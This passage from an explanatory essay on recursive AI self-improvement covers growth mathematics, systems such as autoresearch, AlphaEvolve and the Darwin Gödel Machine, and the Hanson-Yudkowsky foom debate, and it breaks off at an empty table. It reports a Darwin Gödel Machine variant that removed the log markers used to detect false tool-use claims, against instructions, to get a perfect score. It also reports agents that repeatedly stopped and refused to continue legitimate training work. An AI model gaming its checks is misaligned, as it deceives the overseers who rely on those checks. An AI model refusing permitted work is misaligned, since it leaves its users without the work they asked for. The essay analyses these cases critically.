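In every equation so far, an improvement feeds back into research instantly. In practice, somebody has to write the new code, train the model and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one full cycle the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every round of self-improvement takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite too, however large the gains become. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the time per round has to shrink towards zero.

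The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If each takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier example of a singularity, the total is finite. Ord's theorem states that there is a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total while the gains in capability add up to infinity.

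The size of each gain matters little. Capability could rise by just one point per round and still become infinite in a finite time if the rounds shortened fast enough. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a process of this type in 1985, in which AI would do the work of making computers faster and each doubling of speed would halve the time to the next.

Consider again the example with *r* = 1.2. The first ten doublings take 5.8 years, and the eleventh would take three months. Suppose that a round can't get any shorter than that, perhaps because training a model takes that long. Capability from then on depends on what each round achieves:

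| Time after the tenth doubling | No minimum length | Three-month rounds, each a doubling | Three-month rounds, growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 38-fold | 16-fold | 26-fold |
| 2 years | infinite | 256-fold | about 5,200-fold |
| 3 years | infinite | 4,096-fold | about 91 million-fold |

In the third column, growth settles into a fast exponential. In the last column, the first round doubles capability and later rounds bring larger gains, in line with *r* = 1.2, until the twelfth round multiplies capability by 22. This growth is faster than exponential, but capability is finite at every date. Ord concludes that such growth, which looks like a curiosity in the continuous equations, is the normal result once rounds take time.

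His result weakens predictions of a literal singularity, including the one in the six-year simulation. It weakens predictions of an explosion in the looser sense much less, since the third column still shows sixteenfold gains every year. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerously fast.

A round of improvement could be much shorter in some parts of AI development than in others. Ord suggests seconds for improving the software around a model, months for improving how laboratories train it, and decades for replacing the most advanced method of printing chips. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements quickly. Forethought ranks the chip loops as the most likely to sustain acceleration, but they are also among the slowest to complete.

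Ord finds it fairly plausible that progress would start at the exponential rate people can achieve, accelerate as AI shortens each round of improvement, settle into a faster exponential when the rounds can't get much shorter, and level off as improvements run out. During the acceleration, an observer would see exactly what the break view predicts and could not tell from the curve how long it would last. Capability would never become infinite even if its monthly growth rate rose by ten percentage points every month forever, though growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months would look like the approach to a singularity.

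The choice of measure can also mislead. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. A system's average time between mistakes could even become infinite simply because it had stopped making mistakes on a particular set of tasks.

### Many inventors can produce the same curve

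None of this mathematics requires a machine that redesigns itself. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treated new ideas as crosses between old ones, like the varieties that plant breeders develop. Each new idea can combine with every existing one. If one pair in a hundred produces something useful, a new idea in a field with 50 ideas leads to 0.5 more ideas on average, and invention soon dies out. In a field with 200, it leads to two on average, each of those leads to slightly more than two, and invention runs away.

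Weitzman expected the runaway growth to end because testing combinations costs money. In his model, there are soon more untried pairs than any economy can test, and growth then settles at a rate that depends on how much people invest in testing. So a distributed process can have its own bottleneck, and this one is closely related to the Evaluation Problem.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. He and his colleagues turned the idea into an equation for the number of different goods, *M*. A simple version, which ignores goods that disappear and improvements to single goods, is

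$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \sum_{i=2}^{M_t} \alpha^{i} \binom{M_t}{i}$$

The last term counts the possible combinations of *i* goods, and α^*i* is the fraction of them that work. If α is 0.01, one pair in 10,000 is useful, one set of three in a million, and so on. Starting from ten goods, the equation gives roughly these results:

| Step | Number of goods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1,040 | 20 |
| 1,605 | 50 |
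| 1,770 | 100 |
| 1,830 | 200 |
| 1,850 | more than 1,000 |

One or two steps later the number passes 100 million. Almost nothing seems to happen for more than a thousand steps, and then nearly all the growth comes at once, although the rule and α never change. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018), by Koppl, Devereaux, Kauffman and colleagues, uses a model of this type to explain the Industrial Revolution as the sudden end of a very long, slow build-up.

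Like Roodman's simulated economy, the model can produce a sudden rise without a sudden cause, but its last few steps are not a realistic forecast. With 400 goods, the possible combinations already outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, and people would have to find the useful ones. Weitzman's limit on testing would apply long before that. The equation also counts goods without weighting them by importance.

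Runaway growth is therefore poor evidence for a single self-improving system. The labour in the equation for automated research could come from one large AI, a million copies in one company, or different systems all over the world, and the exponent would be the same if their returns were the same. Kremer's loop of people and ideas involved no machines, yet its exponent was above 1 for most of human history. Conversely, a program that works only on itself can soon level off, as Yampolskiy's compiler did.

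## Do today's self-improving AI programs work by trial and selection?

Several programs built since 2025 come very close to Campbell's scheme. A language model proposes changes, and a test determines which ones the program keeps. An earlier, much stricter design would have changed itself only after proving that the change would help.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this design in 2003 and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

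1. The machine starts with a program for pursuing its goal and a second program that searches for proofs.
2. Its axioms describe its own code and hardware, its surroundings and the goal.
3. The second program looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would serve the goal better than continuing to search.
4. When it finds one, the machine makes the change, which can also replace the proof searcher.

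Such a system improves itself by reasoning alone. If the axioms are correct, every change is worth making, and the proof also covers the change's effects on later changes. But according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version was feasible until capable language-model agents arrived, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, one of the best-known systems to follow, replaced the proof with a test.

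For example, suppose someone wants to know whether a language model would learn faster if it took in twice as much text at each step. A proof would need axioms describing the text and how a network of millions of numbers responds to it, and nobody has them. Testing the change on a small model takes a few minutes. The missing axioms would stop the machine first, but even with them it would have to pass up some good changes, because Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof.

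Testing gives a weaker guarantee, because a change that helped in the cases tried may do harm elsewhere.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program that lets a coding agent, such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex, experiment overnight on the training of a small language model. According to Karpathy (2026), the agent edits one file, which contains the model's design and the training procedure. The model then trains for exactly five minutes and is scored on how well it predicts text held back from training. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries something else. This allows about twelve experiments an hour.

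People set almost everything else. The training data and scoring code are in a second file that the agent must not change, and a third file contains instructions that a person writes and revises.

Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, or one success in 35 attempts. The public version runs twelve experiments an hour, which would give only 576 in two days, so either the figures are imprecise or Karpathy's private version ran faster. The *Leaderboard* for nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small models cheaply, doesn't give the number of experiments. It records that the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on eight graphics processors, a saving of 11 percent.

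People had made a bigger improvement on the same task a few days earlier. The table of records in *nanochat* shows the time falling from 2.76 hours to 2.02 when the project switched to a different training dataset. Karpathy had tried several datasets without success before another contributor found that one. The public version of autoresearch couldn't have made the switch, because the dataset is set in the file the agent may not edit.

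Critics said that Karpathy had reinvented automated tuning, which laboratories had used for years to adjust settings such as how fast a model learns. On Hacker News, an online forum for programmers, he called the criticism short-sighted but conceded that the agent "seems to currently default to something resembling hyperparameter tuning" unless it gets more specific instructions. For the next round, he told it to look for ideas in a project where people compete to train a small model quickly. It produced new code for the model's design as well as new settings, and training time fell to 1.65 hours.

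One commenter still thought a conventional search would have found most of the changes much faster. That may be true of the settings, but such a search can't read another project's code and adapt what it finds. The second round also depended on a person choosing where the agent should look, and on other people having put good ideas there.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, applies a similar loop to any problem whose solutions a computer can score. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve gives Gemini, Google's language model, some earlier attempts with their scores, and Gemini proposes edits. AlphaEvolve then runs the edited programs and stores promising ones in a database, from which it draws examples for the next round.

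Autoresearch builds each experiment on the best version so far, so it can get stuck when every small change makes things worse but a larger one would help. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of different kinds of solutions, including some without the top score, so it can also build on those.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth. One result was a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needed 49. The test in this case amounts to a proof, because anyone can check by algebra that the method always gives the right answer. AlphaEvolve didn't have to prove in advance that its edits would lead to such a method.

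AlphaEvolve's most important result for RSI was a faster way to carry out one of the calculations used in training Gemini. The calculation ran 23 percent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. It had therefore taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so no speedup of that calculation could have saved more than that.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the loop to the agent that makes the changes. It begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and organises its work. The system repeats four steps:

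1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers are more likely to be chosen, but so are agents with few offspring.
2. A fixed procedure studies the parent's failures and suggests what to improve.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks and, if it works at all, joins the archive.

Over 80 rounds, its score on the full set of tasks rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used the same set-up to test a successor. To save money, the system first tests each new agent on only ten tasks, then on 50 more if it does well enough. Ten tasks can easily give a misleading measure of an agent's ability. If tasks were independent, an agent able to solve 30 percent of them would get two or fewer right about 38 percent of the time, while one able to solve 14 percent would get three or more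 right about 15 percent of the time.

The archive offers some protection against such mistakes, since one bad result doesn't erase earlier agents. It also keeps agents that score poorly but may have better descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this productivity exactly would be enough to reproduce the original Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate it from the descendants it has already tried.

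*Hyperagents* removes a different restriction. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that suggests what to improve, and the agent can't change it. Getting better at programming helps the agent edit its own code, but getting better at an unrelated task, such as writing poetry, would not. Zhang and colleagues put the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, and the agent can rewrite all of it.

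They ran it for 100 rounds on two very different tasks at once: predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They repeated the experiment five times and report the median score.

| Version | Predicting acceptance | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improver | 0.000 | 0.213 |
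| No archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The full system did much better than versions without an archive or without an editable improver, but its lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The self-edited improver saves human work, but so far it has only roughly caught up with what engineers could write for these tasks. The zeros in the first column also exaggerate the progress. The starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early gain came from learning the right format.

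### What exactly gets better?

Some of these programs improve a solution to a task, some improve the *scaffold* (the tools, instructions and memory that surround a model), and some improve the model itself.

| System | What varies | Test | What it keeps | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | One training file | Prediction score after five minutes | The best version so far | Data, score, time limit, instructions |
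| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | The user's evaluation program | A varied set of programs | The problem and its evaluation |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Programming tasks | An archive of agents | Model, tasks, choice of parents, how to suggest changes |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including its improver | Tasks in several fields | An archive of agents | Model, tasks, choice of parents |

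Autoresearch improves a solution, in this case a program for training a language model. The model being trained is different from, and much smaller than, the model doing the research, as Kahn points out, so the process only looks like self-improvement. *nanochat* compares talking to such a small model to talking to a kindergartener, so it could hardly take over the next round of research.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents improve the scaffold around a language model. The model itself stays frozen and has to get any information it lacks from its tools and test results. Even so, the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score by changing only the scaffold. Some of these gains carry over to other models. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that an agent evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 57.0 percent on a set of real software repairs when it ran on GPT-5, matching the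 best agents designed by people.

AlphaEvolve also mainly improves solutions, but a faster calculation it found was used to train Gemini, the model that proposes its edits. This cut training time by 1 percent, and DeepMind acknowledged that the feedback takes months. No other program in the table has output that feeds back into the model that produced it.

Theoretical claims about these systems can sound more decisive than they are. Zhang and colleagues observe that an agent able to rewrite its Python code could in principle build any program that a computer can run. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if the model and other outside resources stay fixed, one unchanging program could simulate the whole process, including its archive. Both claims can be true, but neither establishes how quickly the agent would find anything useful, which is what the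 two sides disagree about.

### Fewer failures per success

On the continuation view, the table describes a familiar process. People choose a problem and write a test, something produces variants, and the better ones become the starting point for more. People already worked this way in the competition that Karpathy sent his agent to learn from. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time to train a small model from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each contributor could start from the previous record, and a change counted only if it made training faster.

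Defenders of the break view can accept all this and still argue that these programs generate variants by informed guesses rather than at random. A language model is trained on much of the research literature and can use the results of the last experiment to propose the next. Karpathy made the same point when he dismissed comparisons with older methods that relied on random variation. Engineers also make informed guesses, though, so this distinguishes AI from natural selection but not from earlier technology.

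A better argument for a break would be that the number of failures per success falls as the system improves. The rate of one success in 35 can't show this, because it comes from a single agent that didn't change. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea more directly, using agents that had evolved on tasks involving conference papers and robots. They froze the agents' improvers and gave each one 50 attempts to produce a better agent for a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. The evolved improvers made large gains, while the original improver's median gain was zero. In a further experiment, nearly all of the benefit came from the improver rather than from the task skills that came with it. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine gained almost nothing, even after they were adapted by hand.

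So a program got better at producing improvements, and the skill carried over to a task it had never seen. That meets Yampolskiy's requirement that a system get better at getting better, at least for one step. Some of the evolved improvers' new methods were ordinary, such as keeping a memory between rounds and tracking which changes had worked, but these help human researchers too. The main weakness is that the starting agent again scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. An improver that had already learned to fix formats would have had a large advantage, so the result does little to show whether it had learned anything deeper. A fairer test would start from an agent that already gives answers in the right format.

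People who see a break also point to speed. A five-minute cycle is much shorter than the time a person needs to think of an experiment, write the code and run it. But the cycle is that short because the model being trained is tiny, and a frontier laboratory can't train a full-sized model in five minutes. Kahn reports that Karpathy's answer is to have many agents tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges". This would speed up the search considerably, but it wouldn't shorten the final training run. Until that run finishes, the agents proposing the changes are no more capable than before.

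### Do the gains continue, and do they transfer?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that every experiment designed to test sustained self-improvement has produced small gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. He cites no evidence for this broad claim, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper had already reported a longer series of gains. He also says that people define the search space, the test and the way in which systems produce variants. By 2026 Hyperagents could rewrite the method of producing variants, so that part of his argument is out of date, but he is still right that people define the test.

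The more careful evidence for a plateau comes from Prime Intellect, a company that had agents compete in a version of the same training competition and published about 10,000 run logs. Its agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Codex sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings, while Claude Opus repeatedly stopped and refused to continue.

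METR found something similar but drew a weaker conclusion. Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent working with a person, and none of the four introduced a deep new idea. One agent noticed that the software had been ignoring a setting for months, which every human contributor had missed. METR cautions that four randomly chosen recent human records might look no deeper. Most progress didn't need deep ideas, since shallow and moderate changes accounted for about 21-fold of the total 31-fold speed-up. An agent that can only combine known methods could therefore make a lot of progress before running out of methods to combine, at least where people have left plenty of them.

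Transfer to moderately larger models looks promising. Autoresearch found its improvements on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on a 24-layer one. They held up on a different test, too. The agent had been improving text prediction, but nanochat's leaderboard compares models on 22 other evaluations. Five identical runs with the new settings averaged 0.2690 on these, above the 0.2565 needed to match GPT-2. Simple overfitting to the first test would be unlikely to produce that result.

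Even so, both models are tiny by current standards, and METR warns that some tricks help only at small scale. The best example of a discovery that also worked at larger scale is Muon, a training method that humans introduced for the third record in the competition. It was later used in full-sized models such as Kimi K2. No agent in METR's count had produced anything comparable by April 2026.

### Could a machine write the test?

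A program that improves by selection also gets better at exploiting any gap between the test and what people wanted. As one commenter on Hacker News pointed out, Autoresearch's five-minute limit could favour changes that make a model learn fast at first but do worse in a long run. A loop that kept whichever run scored best would also sometimes pick a winner by chance. When Karpathy trained the same model seven times with identical settings, three of the runs nanochat lists fell short of GPT-2's score and four passed it.

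The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a plainer case. Its developers had asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, and they checked for false claims by looking for certain markers in the agents' logs. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The archive preserved each step, so the developers could trace what had happened. They caught the problem because they could read the code and knew what they had meant the test to measure.

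That would be harder if the system also wrote the test. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways selection can go wrong. A fixed test with a bias will keep favouring the wrong variants. A test that changes can drift, particularly if the system revises it using outputs that the old test selected, because the old test's blind spots then shape the new one. Language models already grade each other's work in some training methods, and AlphaEvolve can use a model to score qualities that are hard to express in code, such as simplicity.

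The robot task in *Hyperagents* shows that a machine-made test can also work well. A reward function is a test that scores a robot's movements so that the robot can learn from them. The agents had practised writing rewards for walking forward and then had to write one that would get the robot's body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly, the obvious choice, scored 0.348. The evolved agents reached a median of 0.372 because their rewards usually taught the robot to jump, while other approaches often left it standing as tall as it could. The agents' indirect test was therefore better for learning than the height measure people cared about, though the researchers knew this only because they still measured height themselves.

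## Would improvement happen inside one system or across many?

Karpathy's research agent worked alone, but its second round of improvements drew on code that strangers had published. A far more capable system might still depend on outsiders, or it might discover so much by itself that it no longer needed them. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated which was more likely in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008.

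### The UberTool company

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help improve one another, spends millions improving them, and keeps the main results to itself. It emerges only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Sets of tools had improved each other in quick bursts before, but the bursts usually ran out. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed how fast the world economy grew.

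The nearest real case Hanson knew was Engelbart's group, which had a tight improvement loop and a head start of years but displaced nobody. Hanson doubted that a visit to the future would have helped much, because a good tool depends on thousands of small insights that a large community of builders and users accumulates. Yudkowsky attributed the failure to weak recursion. He argued that Engelbart's tools did little to make his team better at inventing tools, whereas a better brain is better at everything a brain does.

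Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. A lead tends to be large when a few crucial choices determine quality, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small when information leaks, competitors share standards, or firms buy inputs from each other, since the winner's suppliers then gain too. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry made many groups rich. Hanson thought this was mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

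By December Hanson had decided that the main disagreement was about "locality", or whether the growth would happen in one place. He distinguished a system's *architecture*, its most important and least modular features, from its *content*, the many small parts that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mainly through content, developers can sell it to each other and copy it, and the whole industry may grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead of the rest. A single project would need a rapid series of architectural insights to do that. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

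Yudkowsky expected the insights to exist. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a definition of *foom* in which the process would take weeks or hours, and the resulting system could soon deliver technology that would take people decades. Yudkowsky compared the AI researchers of 2008 to alchemists, who memorised what they could do with acid and complained that gold was hard to make. Chemistry became much easier once people understood it. Hanson replied that some systems are just a mass of details, and nobody can master them without mastering the details.

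### Did deep changes speed things up before?

The two also disagreed about history. Yudkowsky had traced its epochs to rare changes, such as sex and science, that improved the process of improvement itself. Hanson argued that if such changes matter most, growth should have jumped most when they occurred.

Hanson thought the record gave this idea little support. Of five major events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago, perhaps two were changes of the right kind. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry depended on networks of specialists, which could form only once the economy was large and dense enough.

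Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his scheme, and that he hadn't thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why a deep change should cause a speed-up in the future if earlier ones hadn't. The question weakens Yudkowsky's use of history and leaves his prediction resting almost entirely on theory. It doesn't refute the prediction, because Yudkowsky thought no earlier change had reached the whole process that produces inventions.

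Hanson and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing on what would settle the matter. Hanson wanted evidence that powerful architectural insights lie close together, either in AI research or in evolution. Yudkowsky asked how much of the problem of AI "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. He added that whether such insights exist is a separate question from how soon they would be found and by how large a group.

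Yudkowsky also pointed out a limit to Hanson's argument. Even if no AI gets far ahead of the others, all of them together could still leave people far behind.

### What language models did to both positions

Most large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers have refined it considerably, but much of the later progress came from training models on more text with more computing power. A single model can now write software, translate and answer medical questions.

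Yudkowsky sees this as a victory. Longterm Wiki quotes his claims that Hanson didn't expect anything like GPT-3 to exist and thought developers would have to train systems separately in many fields. Hanson had also written warmly about Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and language models learned far more from reading text. Hanson's favourite route to AI was the emulation, a scanned human brain running on a computer. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain scanning, which makes Hanson's position less relevant. It adds that the researcher Paul Christiano has taken over the case for gradual change.

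But Yudkowsky had been wrong about how people would build such systems. In 2008 he was emphatic that he was not using neural networks. He listed several schemes that let people believe they could build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural-network algorithms on it. Language models came from a very similar scheme, and their makers still can't explain in detail how they work. Their development also looks more like Hanson's industry than Yudkowsky's lone project. Several companies use similar designs, hire each other's staff, and depend on chips, data and money from the rest of the economy.

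Longterm Wiki quotes a LessWrong retrospective's verdict that Hanson "probably does a little better" on specific predictions. That margin is too small to be strong evidence, and a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* complained that the scoring attributed views to Hanson that he wouldn't have accepted. More importantly, people did nearly all of the research behind the models that both men claim as evidence. The two men were arguing about what happens when a system does its own research, and the success of language models hardly tests that.

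### Drexler's network of tools

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the idea of a machine rewriting itself is older than modern AI and describes it inaccurately. His essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a network of specialised tools that each remove some drudgery from research, while people set the goals and connect the tools.

One of his examples is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect its errors. Researchers used to derive the formulas for this by hand for each new family of models, which was slow and led to mistakes. Theano and later software derived them automatically, so more people could try more designs. Another example is the choice of training settings, where better search methods often cut the computation tenfold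 or more compared with trying every combination on a grid. Many of today's tools are themselves AI systems, so AI is already helping to improve AI, but through thousands of tools and the people who use them.

Drexler expects that relieving one bottleneck will bring a modest gain but that relieving all of them would bring a revolution, and he treats the comprehensive automation of research as a matter of time. He thinks a collection of narrow tools can have a wide range of abilities, and that coordinating them is one more task for a tool, so no single tool has to be generally intelligent.

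Language models make this separation less clear. The same model can write the code, run the other tools and review the results. Drexler recognises this and calls such models a more integrated kind of generality. But if one model does most of the jobs in the network, improving it improves most of the network at once, which restores much of the older picture of a single system improving itself. His mechanism is also compatible with a single company owning every tool. He considers that the whole ecosystem might collapse into one powerful, opaque agent, but thinks deliberate opposition will probably prevent it. That prediction depends on what people do, because the technology he describes doesn't guarantee it.

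### The scribe and the grain accounts

In March 2026, Evans and colleagues went further than Drexler. They argue that intelligence was never really a property of individuals, so we should not expect a solitary superintelligent machine. They say every earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit of thought.

Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy then moved some of the thinking into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who recorded grain deliveries didn't understand how his accounts served the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than he was. Language models continue the sequence because they learn from the accumulated records of human communication. Evans and colleagues expect the next stage to involve billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem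 could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine their answers, and each copy could do the same.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl describes superintelligence as collective and already thousands of years old. He is right if the word covers human societies, but that definition doesn't help predict whether the next increase in intelligence will happen in one company or in many.

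The history is also less one-sided than Evans and colleagues suggest. Human ancestors' brains grew enormously, which counts against their claim that no earlier leap was an upgrade to individual brains. The claim that group size drove primate intelligence is also disputed. In 2017 the anthropologist Alex DeCasien and her colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did.

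The appeal to major evolutionary transitions creates another difficulty, because many separate units can combine into one, as cells did in animals. Someone who expected AI to follow that precedent could reasonably predict that a very large number of agents would behave as a single organism.

### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues take their main experimental evidence from *reasoning models*, language models that have learned to write out their working before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), who include Evans and Agüera y Arcas, propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models reason well because their working resembles a conversation between people with different views.

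The study began with 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects. Kim and colleagues gave them to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked for four kinds of behaviour in the working:

- asking a question and answering it
- switching to another point of view
- setting conflicting views against each other
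- reconciling them

DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to switch viewpoint, even after the researchers controlled for its longer reasoning. In its reasoning on a chemistry problem, the judge identified five voices, including a sceptical one that kept checking the others' assumptions. The ordinary model used one voice and got the wrong answer.

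Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini could count voices by giving it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely matched the real numbers (rank correlation 0.86). It assigned 82 percent of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69 percent when there were four. Gemini did reasonably well, but detecting five voices in a text doesn't show that five separate reasoners produced it, because one novelist can write convincing dialogue for five characters. The researchers explicitly decline to choose between a simulated group and one mind simulating a group.

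The researchers then tried to change the behaviour directly. They took a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and applied a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns. One of its 32,768 patterns tends to be active at words such as "Oh!", when a speaker expresses surprise or realises something. The researchers strengthened or weakened that pattern while the model played Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

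The model solved 27.1 percent of 1,024 puzzles without interference and 54.8 percent when the researchers strengthened the pattern. All four conversational behaviours increased, as did useful habits such as checking an answer and abandoning a failed approach.

This large effect shows that the pattern affects accuracy, but two other results make it less likely that conversation itself is responsible. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational pattern raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Weakening the surprise pattern made all four behaviours less common, yet accuracy fell only from 27.1 to 23.8 percent. In a puzzle that requires trying many combinations, a push towards "Oh!" may help mainly because it gets the model to stop and try something else.

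Kim and colleagues also tested whether training produces this behaviour without anyone requesting it. They trained a small model on Countdown, with 90 percent of the reward for a correct answer and 10 percent for the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent over 250 steps, and its output showed more self-questioning and more conflict between approaches. The model didn't become much better at reconciling those approaches, which suggests that they competed more than they cooperated.

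Before this training, the researchers also gave some models examples of dialogue and gave others single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps, the version of one model that had seen dialogue scored 38 percent, and the version that had seen single-voice solutions scored 28. In a second model, the two versions scored 40 and 18 percent respectively after 150 steps. Dialogue therefore seems to be a good format for learning to solve these puzzles, but a version of the first model that had seen no examples of either kind eventually caught up.

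Evans and colleagues claim that conversational structure causally accounts for large reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. Their interventions support a narrower claim, because they were done on small models, mostly with a number puzzle, and the evidence about the large models is statistical.

Even a stronger result would be weak evidence that intelligence has to spread across a society, because every voice in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning comes from one network with one training history and one owner. If a model can get the benefits of disagreement by arguing with itself, it may need other minds less than people do. On this point, the study seems to support Yudkowsky's view at least as much as that of Evans and colleagues.

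### What TSMC can't write down

Simulated voices can disagree about how to use what a model knows, but they can't supply anything it never learned. *Tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people have but can't fully put into words, is the basis for a stronger argument that improvement would happen across many systems.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded using published descriptions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one, and even those people couldn't always say what made their laser work.

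Chip-making has the same problem on a much larger scale. Intel made it a policy to copy each successful factory exactly, including details that seemed irrelevant, because its engineers couldn't be sure which ones affected the result. When the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, built a factory in Arizona, it trained American recruits in Taiwan and brought experienced staff from there. It still postponed production from 2024 to 2025 and blamed a shortage of skilled workers. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and ASML depends on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. An AI system that had read everything published would still lack much of what these firms know.

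This is a good reason to doubt that one system could soon take over the whole chain from design to manufacture. It is much less of an obstacle to the software loop, which needs no new factory, and a laboratory can buy chips without knowing how to make them. Tacit knowledge also protects whoever has it. Chip-making know-how is spread over many firms, but at several steps a single firm dominates because rivals can't copy what it knows. AI laboratories may have similar know-how about running very large training projects, which could keep competitors out as TSMC's does.

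### Whose self?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. A group of AI agents that may look like a research community usually consists of many instances with the same training. He compares this closed loop to a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. He argues that recursive gains require variety in what enters the loop, and that something has to supply it.

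As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions from unpublished human papers, and the papers' authors then judged the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering, but they persisted with failing approaches and made poor use of feedback. This result fits his diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because a varied group of agents might have had the same weaknesses. The study of reasoning models suggests a partial answer, since training can make a single model disagree with itself more. But the model's voices probably still share biases, as Trammell's copies do.

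Whether the agents are copies also matters, because a thousand copies can amount to a single system in every way that affects who controls it.

| Arrangement | Running programs | Underlying models | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
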